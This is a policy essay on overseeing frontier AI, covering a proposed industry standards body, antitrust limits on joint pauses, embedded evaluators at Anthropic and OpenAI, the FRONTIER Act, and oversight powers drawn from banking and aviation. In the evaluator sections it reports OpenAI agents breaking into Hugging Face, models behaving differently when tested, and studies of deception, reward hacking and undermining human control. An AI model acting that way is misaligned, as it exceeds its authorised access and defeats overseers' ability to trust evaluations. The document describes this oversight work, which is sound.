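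Other governments also may not accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. CEPA, a think tank, already describes the overlapping efforts of the United States, the EU, the G7 and the UN as a "cacophony".

The fourth question is whether a standards body could get access to models and recruit people able to test them. Outside testers usually get access only with the developer's consent, under a non-disclosure agreement, and for one release at a time. Most people who can test these models well work for the companies that make them. Hassabis hopes to attract such people with industry money, but they might later return to the companies whose models they had tested.

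Finally, the science of measuring AI models is not settled. Once models reach the top of a benchmark's scale, their scores no longer distinguish them. Evaluators often report a score without saying how uncertain it is. A certificate also goes out of date when the developer changes the model.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want specification writing, shared testing infrastructure and evaluation to be organised and funded separately from the beginning. One group, funded entirely from outside the AI industry, would write the specifications, which define "safe" and "tested". Industry would pay for the testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

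Under this division, companies fund the work where their money is probably least dangerous. Writing definitions is cheap compared with running large tests, so a government or charity could afford it. The people who write the definitions would still need to understand the newest models, and independent experts who do are scarce. Whoever builds the testing tools could also influence the results, since evaluators tend to measure what their tools make easy to measure.

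### Industry, government or something in between

The case for letting the industry regulate itself is partly practical, since the companies have the experts and the money and can start without waiting for Congress. They can also revise a test within weeks, while an agency may need months to change a rule. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the best model but thinks a body like it may be the closest thing to regulation that the Trump administration will allow.

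Opponents fear that the largest companies would write rules that suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them. Cohere competes with these labs, and its safety framework scored lowest of the 12 in the comparison described earlier, so it has reasons to dislike strict standards. But the worry is reasonable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, which startups would find much harder.

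In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, written for the Brookings Institution, former Federal Communications Commission chair Tom Wheeler discusses the need to make sure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Unlike a private body, a public regulator could require every company to take part, including those that oppose the idea, and punish any that refused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which could block a dangerous model from its first day. Altman prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He wants a US-led forum that certifies countries and companies and uses access to AI models and markets to make them comply.

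In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) argues that an American agency would be too close to the president. He says the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 means that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. A president could dismiss an AI regulator who blocked a favoured company's model, or press a regulator to punish a critic. Three days before Gadinis's article, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The changes of leadership at CAISI suggest that the danger is real. Gadinis's argument also counts against Hassabis's original plan, because the SEC is one of the agencies the president now controls.

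Gadinis would copy accounting instead. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for about 25 years it was in effect a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the accountants made the standards board independent of the firms funding it, requiring members to work full-time and cut their ties to firms. A foundation outside their control paid their salaries. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators from several countries has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it has no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

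Under a similar arrangement for AI, an independent board would write the standard and auditors would check that each company followed it. No single president could control the board, because regulators from several countries would share the veto. Gadinis thinks companies have already built much of what the auditors would check. For instance, Microsoft's review process for sensitive uses of AI has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once led the company to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But companies cannot provide an independent check that they followed their own procedures.

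This is an attractive design, but its history also supports Wheeler. The accountants gave up control only after the SEC refused to accept their standards, 28 years after they had started. SAFA's founders would face less pressure if no government insisted on changes. The EU could perhaps do what the SEC did, by recognising SAFA's tests under the AI Act only if SAFA's board became independent of the companies.

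### When competitors agree to slow down

The last step of Hassabis's plan, a coordinated slowdown, could break American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal without hearing any justification. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to stop developing new models for six months, a court might consider that a limit on output.

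A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it did weigh the benefits. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites a case in which a society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price and defended the ban by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since the dangers could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not their customers.

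The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause, and so should other companies working on similar models. Felstead compares several versions of this scheme:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself to pause | Low | Competitors can carry on |
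| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who can order pauses | Medium | One company's failed test stops its competitors' work |
| The companies sign an agreement to pause | High | A court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| A law requires the pause | Very low | Congress has to pass it |

An agreement between companies to pause needs clear commitments, notice of failed tests and penalties for cheating if it is to work. All of these are evidence that the agreement exists, which makes it easier to prosecute under antitrust law. Companies that lose a private antitrust case have to pay three times the damage they caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government has decided not to. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against a pause that a court would eventually have allowed.

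The same uncertainty can discourage milder forms of cooperation, such as the joint safety testing, information sharing and resource pooling considered in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). SAFA's standards for incident reports and auditors would probably be easier to defend than a pause, because they would not limit what anyone could sell. A rule that every member must delay each release for testing would be riskier.

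The government could fairly easily remove some of the doubt about how antitrust law treats safety agreements. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum. New guidelines could explain when the agencies would weigh the benefits of a safety agreement. Congress could go further and exempt certain kinds of cooperation, as it already does for companies that share information about cyberattacks. An earlier Lawfare article discusses this option. Felstead does not want a general exemption, because companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

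European companies and American companies selling in Europe face a similar rule in Article 101 of the EU treaty, although it exempts some agreements whose benefits outweigh their harm to competition. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines how AI developers could cooperate on safety without breaking Article 101.

Dropping government oversight has made a slowdown legally harder. Under Hassabis's plan, the government would have supervised the standards body, and Congress could have given it the power to order a slowdown. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. SAFA would have to rely on its members' agreement. In September Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported him. Each can slow his own company down, but if they sign a contract with one another to do so, they may have to defend it in court.

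### Questions that a test cannot settle

Hassabis ends his essay by asking what economic models a world with very capable AI will need and what values people will want to live by. He writes that these questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone" and wants every part of society to help answer them. But he does not give the standards body a role in this or propose another institution to do it. SAFA's plans are narrower still. It would concentrate on testing and auditing rather than general ethical principles, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

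There are good reasons to keep the remit of these bodies narrow. Testers can agree fairly well on whether a model helped somebody break into a computer, but they cannot determine by testing how much unemployment is acceptable. Engineers and company representatives have no mandate to decide that for everyone else. A body with a wider remit might also spend so long arguing about inequality that it neglected biological weapons.

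Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that people would distrust a body that tested for the dangers that worry companies and security agencies but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. The technical work would also involve ethical choices. Suppose tests suggest that a model would speed up the search for new medicines but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a major attack. Somebody would have to decide whether the benefit justifies the risk, and more testing would only make the estimates more precise. Early access also raises a question of fairness. If a large bank can use a new model to repair its software weeks before a small hospital can, the hospital may still be exposed when attackers get the model.

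The standards body could publish the level of risk behind each threshold and its reasons for choosing that level, consult people outside the industry and answer their objections. An elected government could instead set the level of risk itself and leave the body to work out how to measure it.

To oversee systemic risk, a standards body would also need to know how many customers rely on the same model. Hassabis's plan would exempt the hiring model because it is too weak to count as frontier-class, and testing it alone would not show how many employers relied on it. FINRA collects this kind of information through a database to which brokers must report most of their bond trades, so it can see patterns across the market that no single firm can. None of the published plans for an AI standards body includes an equivalent. SAFA could start by requiring members' incident reports to list the suppliers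 and models involved and the other customers that use them. That would help trace a fault that spreads through a frontier model, but pymetrics would not be a member, and the people its customers rejected would not appear in any incident report.

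## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with almost the same access to a company's models, documents and staff as an employee. They can examine training, internal use and the company's own safety tests as well as the finished product, whereas a standards body that receives a model 30 days before release cannot see what the company did with it in the months before.

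Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has an interest in promoting embedded evaluation because it now does this work. But the Hugging Face incident makes its first two points hard to dispute.

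In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that every frontier AI company give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess training processes. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down.

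Anthropic committed without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei had asked for more in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for both the aviation-style regulator mentioned earlier and compulsory testing by qualified third parties. The September proposal has no legal force, but companies could start on it at once.

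### Terms of access

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving METR staff employee-like access. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes (see also Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and less freedom to publish.

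OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Detailed terms are available in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes an assessment that runs as follows:

1. Transluce and OpenAI agree on a subject. In this case it is how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.
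2. OpenAI checks the proposed staff for security problems and conflicts of interest, and has to approve them.
3. For six weeks from early December, the staff work at OpenAI. They can test a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read selected tests, many records of earlier training runs, and documents setting out OpenAI's case that its models are safe.
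4. If they want more, they ask, and OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
5. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce controls the rest of the text and can tell readers if the removals affected its conclusions.
6. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the full report.

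OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. The most restrictive term bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the committee will learn those results. Many of the employees who spoke to Axios in November were worried about these internal models.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
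| **Staff** | 6 | 6 | Not announced |
| **Length** | Ongoing | 4 months | 6 weeks |
| **Access** | Employee-like | Training, tests and internal use, within set rules | A few models and selected records |
| **Publication** | Redactions but no veto | Redactions; may explain its limits | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

Apollo's team has a broader task than Transluce's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.

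NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Transluce agrees that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge. A short trial is a sensible way to work out security arrangements, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Whether OpenAI expands access for that assessment will be a better test of Altman's pledge than the pilot.

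### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its first findings from inside Anthropic on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If models help build their successors, people have less time to test each one and improve its safeguards.

METR's work with Anthropic took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the new access. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

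METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check the reasoning that relies on that evidence. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

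A second document shows more clearly what inside access can add. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and added that a higher figure was plausible. No outsider could have noticed this difference without access to both versions.

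Earlier, in a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then prepared an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and promised another if the public version differed from what it expected in ways that affected its opinion. Criticism can therefore improve a company's account of its risks, but METR had no power to make Anthropic change the report or any of its models.

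### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The two groups do similar daily work. At the largest American banks, teams of examiners read internal reports and question managers throughout the year. But these examiners work for public authorities such as the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. They have a legal right to a bank's records, and the bank cannot send them away. If a bank ignores serious problems, the authorities can fine it, remove its managers or order it to stop a practice.

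Bank examiners keep their reports on individual banks confidential, partly because a bad one could cause a run on the bank. METR cannot order companies to do anything, so publication is its main source of influence. Heavy redaction therefore weakens an AI evaluator much more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner.

Studies of banking suggest that close supervision reduces risk-taking. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks in other districts. The banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that savings institutions in Texas and nearby states took more risks after the office supervising them moved to another city in 1983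 and lost many of its staff. Both studies are about supervisors with legal powers, so they do not show that evaluators without such powers would have the same effect.

Evaluators working inside a company may also become too close to it. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision of banks. He interviewed its staff and found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. One person told him that capture, in which overseers come to serve those they oversee, had set in within three weeks of their arrival at a bank. Beim interviewed only a few people, but they had little reason to exaggerate their own institution's failings.

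The examiner's employer matters too. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. The study found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Differences in resources and concern for the local economy explained more of the gap.

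SE Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR is funded by donations and promises to disclose conflicts of interest it cannot remove, but these measures address financial conflicts better than social ones. Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. But the claim that METR cannot be a meaningful check has looked too strong since November, when METR published a less reassuring account than the company's own.

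Bank regulators move examiners between banks and make senior examiners wait a year before joining a bank they have examined. OpenAI's protocols also include a cooling-off period. Rotation would be harder in AI because few people can do the work, and those who know a company's systems well take months to replace.

### Bogen's objection and the FRONTIER Act

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who thinks outside evaluation is valuable but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She said it also needs measurement standards, ways to tell relevant outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix faults and a clear division of responsibility. Without these, it may become a box-ticking exercise.

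Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they had identified. Evaluators inside AI companies who lack the supervisors' legal powers can hardly be expected to do better.

Supporters of embedded assessments largely accept their limits. Transluce writes that the assessments "cannot supplant" other forms of transparency and oversight. Apollo argues that evaluators must first be able to see a problem, which is true, but seeing it does not make a company fix it. Others want a law. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification of AI, calls the FRONTIER Act a starting point.

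Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Rubio-Licht reports that the bill would make companies embed outside evaluators. The bill's text, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier for "ongoing assessment" and give it timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff and systems. However, it does not require the verifier to work permanently in the company's offices.

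This duty would apply to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It would cover internal use as well as released models. The bill answers Bogen's four points to different degrees:

- The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments. Each verifier would propose its own tests and methods, so two companies' results might not be comparable.
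- The verifier would report at least every six months, to the department and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit the findings first. The company would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days, and the department could review redactions that officials considered too broad.
- The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or would do about the recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was adequate.
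- A senior member of the verifier's staff would have to sign each report. The verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved proved unsafe, though it would be immune from most lawsuits.

The third point is close to an act-or-explain rule. A company that failed to respond could face fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill leaves the Commerce Department to decide when a company that responded inadequately must take corrective action. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. This power is much closer to a bank regulator's than anything in the voluntary agreements is.

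The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding, but the company would still choose its verifier, as banks chose their credit-rating agencies. Policy Gradients explains that the bill would also override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. A weak federal system could therefore prevent states from creating stronger ones.

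OpenAI endorsed the bill in September. It does not appear to have become law by early December, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

### Companies testing one another

According to Rubio-Licht, Elon Musk proposed in September that AI companies test one another's models before release, and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies".

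Competitors have the skills and computing power that independent evaluators often lack, and a reason to look hard for faults. If four competitors each had an independent 30% chance of finding a flaw, there would be a 76% chance that at least one found it. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a limited version of this kind of testing in 2025, when each tested the other's publicly available models and published the results.

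The chances would be lower in practice because companies that train models in similar ways may overlook the same faults. A competitor could also exaggerate a flaw to delay a rival, or go easy on the rival in the hope of the same treatment. Most competitors could not get access like METR's, because it would reveal the trade secrets that Anthropic removes from METR's reports. Tests between competitors could therefore add to the work of independent evaluators but not replace it.

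### Comparing what evaluators see

METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could notice things that neither company can see alone. For example, if models at both companies hid their reasoning, a shared training method might be the cause. METR could also discover that several companies rely on the same supplier or the same kind of monitoring, in which case a single flaw could cause failures at all of them. And it could tell each company whether the others were as careless as its staff believed.

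In November, METR found that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of AI abilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Similar access at the other companies could help to settle which explanation is right.

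METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combines findings from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, then based the single public report on what each company allowed it to disclose about that company. The year before, METR had named assessing risk from the whole frontier industry as one of its aims (METR, 2025).

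The public terms of the 2026 agreements give evaluators no right to pool confidential findings. METR's own rules also restrict pooling by limiting the most sensitive information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by code names (METR, 2026). These rules give companies a reason to trust METR, but they may also prevent METR staff working at Anthropic from comparing findings with METR colleagues at OpenAI. For now, METR can safely combine only what each company has agreed to disclose.

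Removing names would not solve this when there are only two companies. If METR reported that one of the two had a certain fault, each would know whether it had the fault itself, and could therefore work out whether the other did. With four companies, each would learn less from a report that two had the fault, but a report that all four had it would still expose them all.

A public authority could receive the details instead. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would get reports on all the largest developers and give Congress a yearly summary of serious incidents without naming the companies. The department could use the reports to start looking for shared causes or suppliers, although the bill does not tell it to. It would know much less about the companies' customers, because the assessments concern catastrophic risks from single incidents, not how many banks, hospitals or employers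 depend on the same model.

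## How much power an outside body should have, tested on one case

An evaluator inside an AI company can find a problem but cannot make the company fix it. An outside body could have any of five degrees of power, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. It gives advice in confidence.
2. It publishes its advice.
3. Whoever receives its recommendations must act on them or explain why not.
4. A researcher or company needs its approval to get funding or to sell in a market.
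5. It can veto a project or use, even one that needs no outside money.

More power makes a body harder to ignore, but it can also make people less willing to tell it things.

### Why pilots report to NASA

In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain because its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same instruction and barely missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines, according to Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

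The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme to collect reports of near misses in 1975 and promised to limit punishment for people who reported promptly. But the FAA could take away a pilot's licence, and pilots did not trust it. General Aviation News (2012) reports that the programme did not receive a single report. The FAA then asked the space agency NASA, which had no power over pilots, to run a new system. It opened in April 1976 and works like this:

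- A pilot, controller or mechanic sends in a report. NASA's analysts may phone for details, and then they remove the names of people and companies.
- The FAA promises not to use the reports to punish anyone. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days and has had no other violation in five years.
- Accidents and crimes are excluded. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

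In a little over 25 years, NASA received almost 580,000 reports. Reynard writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that reports which looked trivial on their own sometimes helped reveal a serious problem.

Reynard directed the system and Connell works at the NASA centre that runs it, so neither is neutral. NASA also changed several things at once. Even so, this is good evidence that people speak more openly to a body that cannot punish them. The FAA kept its powers and still benefited from the reports, so an AI regulator could do the same if a separate service collected reports and removed the names. The drawback is that NASA does not demand fixes for the problems it finds, though Connell thinks staying out of those decisions helps keep people's trust.

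Power can make reviewers cautious too. *From anonymity to "open doors"*, an interview study of IRB members, describes a new member who was appalled by a colleague's research plan but unwilling to discuss it with him outside the meeting. Some boards keep reviewers anonymous to avoid such friction.

Confidential advice also tends to leave little for others to learn from. Only 40% of the ethics consultation services that Taylor and colleagues surveyed usually or always gave a written report even to the person who asked for advice.

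### Publishing advice and requiring an answer

Published advice can warn every company at once, but a company can still ignore it, and publishing it may expose whoever supplied the information. In Sweden, senior judges publish their opinion of many bills before parliament votes. They cannot stop a bill, but the public can see when the government disregards their opinion.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with publication in AI as well. Each company would name the person who can stop a model, give the date the arrangement began, publish figures such as how many decisions changed after somebody objected, and state whether anyone had ever used or tested that power. A small independent body would say publicly whether the company had really answered. One company could begin alone, because the answers would reveal how it makes decisions, not how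 its models work. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if the idea is adopted.

Publicity has had mixed results so far. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made since 2023. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The scores are based only on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they said.

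An act-or-explain rule at least produces an answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes. The law, published on govinfo, gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to reply to each recommendation. The Secretary can refuse but must give reasons, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA has accepted some important recommendations, such as extending cockpit voice recordings to 25 hours, as described in the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*. Others have waited for years because of cost and competing priorities, according to the Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*.

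A deadline for the first reply does not guarantee a quick decision. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites, and the Secretary of Energy has 45 days to answer a recommendation after it is officially published, according to the board's *About Board Recommendations*. The board recommended changes to safety rules in February 2020, and the Secretary accepted some of them that June. A year later, the board revised and repeated its recommendation. The Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision and Reasoning* (2021) followed that October, 20 months after the first recommendation.

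### Conditions and vetoes

As with ethics review, a condition on funding or sales affects people who would never ask for advice, but it doesn't affect anyone who doesn't need the money or the market. It also takes time, and large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones.

Customers and investors can set conditions too. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that hospitals, banks and pension funds will refuse to deal with an AI company that cannot say who can stop its models. This could work well for faults that hurt the customer, since a bank has good reason to avoid software that approves bad loans. It would work poorly for the shared hiring model, because it harms applicants, not the employers who buy it.

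A veto lets a committee stop a company that it cannot persuade, but it also means the committee's mistakes do more harm. The committee might block harmless work by using its veto too readily, or be so reluctant to use it that the power is useless. The Swiss financial regulator had been worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

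Rosenbacke and colleagues propose eventually putting a supervisor inside each frontier company, paid from a shared fund. The supervisor could stop the company from starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. The companies would agree to this by contract, and the limits on training and release would take effect only once a set number had signed. Such a contract could be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma a company would still gain by not signing, so a law would be necessary.

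Governments now have something close to a veto over individual models. The US government froze Anthropic's models in June 2026, and the European Commission has a new power to restrict market access. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, published that April, claimed that no institution could make a frontier company change, delay or withdraw a model, but that is no longer true.

### A proposal to veto military uses

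In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that research institutions should have a veto over military uses of AI. They say researchers already write plenty of ethics statements, but nobody has both the authority and the duty to stop a dangerous use. Responsibility is spread across researchers, universities, funders and military buyers. A university that turns down military money loses ground to one that accepts it, and researchers can end up writing about the risks instead of acting on them.

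At a university, the veto would work as follows:

1. The process starts when the university is about to accept a defence grant or license a technology. Contracts to deploy a system and public releases of code or models would also trigger checks.
2. For a grant or licence, university staff write a memo on the military risks within 10 days.
3. A committee has 30 days to decide on a grant. In the example the authors give, five of its eight members must vote for a veto. If the committee misses the deadline, the grant goes ahead.
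4. The committee publishes its reasons. Researchers can appeal to a separate board, and the committee reconsiders every veto once a year.

The committee could act only on grounds fixed in advance, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control or mass surveillance of ethnic minorities. Licences would require buyers to report how they used the technology and to allow audits. Funders could withdraw money from universities that ignored a veto, and websites that host AI models could block users who broke the terms.

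The proposal is inconsistent about whether the veto covers publication. Sahoo and colleagues say it would cover the transfer and use of research but leave people free to publish. However, their sample grant condition requires the committee to review some work before publication, and they list a veto on individual papers among the missed chances to control facial recognition. The inconsistency matters because a method's use is very hard to control after publication.

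They offer three precedents. International nuclear inspections helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, when some forecasts had predicted more than 20 by the 1980s. But the International Atomic Energy Agency's role is closer to inspecting and warning, because it cannot punish a country itself. It refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members can protect themselves and their allies. IRBs can veto a study, but they do so to protect its participants. Export controls are the closest match, because a government can refuse a sale over what the buyer might do with the product. Violators can face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that a university committee could not impose.

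*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) suggests giving civilian and military research separate staff, models and money. Review boards could assess individual projects, as they do for biosafety. Separation avoids the need to predict every possible use of a finding.

Sahoo and colleagues accept that a hostile government could take over a veto committee and use it to suppress research. They reply that narrow grounds, appeals and public reasons would make this harder, and that the alternative is to leave military AI unrestrained. But a funder could instead begin with an act-or-explain rule and add a veto only if universities kept giving bad reasons.

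### What the model assumes

The proposal includes a small mathematical model of why ethics fails without a veto. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from data.

The first part concerns responsibility. If *n* actors share it equally, each has 1/*n*. The model assumes that an actor can enforce its share only if all the others cooperate, and that each cooperates with probability α. Enforceable responsibility is therefore α^(*n*−1)/*n*. With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, this is 0.95^5/6, or about 13%. The model assumes that a veto raises enforceable responsibility to 100%.

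Most of the drop to 13% comes from dividing by six. Even if all six actors always cooperated, the formula would give only 17%, although together they could enforce everything.

The second part concerns restraint, *r*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If competitors' average restraint is *s*, an actor's payoff is

0.8(1 − *r*)*s* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*²

The first term is the advantage of taking military work, which grows when competitors hold back. The second is the reputation gained from restraint, and the third is the cost of that restraint. The payoff is highest where 0.3 − 0.8*s* − 1.2*r* = 0. If everyone behaves alike, *s* equals *r*, so voluntary restraint settles at 0.3/(1.2 + 0.8), or 15%.

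With a veto, the model sets restraint to whatever level the user enters, such as 80%. The benefit of a veto is therefore an assumption of the model, not a result. Nobody in the model hides what they are doing or moves to another country, and the committee never makes a mistake. The model lists a cost for enforcement, but the formulas for restraint and harm do not use it.

Less generous assumptions give a much lower figure. If the committee recognised 60% of the dangerous transfers, and half of the buyers it blocked found the same technology elsewhere, the veto would prevent only 30% of those transfers.

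The payoffs do support a more modest conclusion, that every actor would gain from a binding rule that raised restraint from 15% to 39%. When everyone shows the same restraint, *r*, each actor's payoff is 1.1*r* − 1.4*r*², which is highest at about 39%. A rule requiring more than about 64% would leave them worse off than no rule, and they would have reason to fight it. The people whom military AI might harm could still want a stricter rule, but the formula doesn't include their interests. The rule also doesn't have to be a veto, since a law or an enforceable contract could raise restraint just as well.

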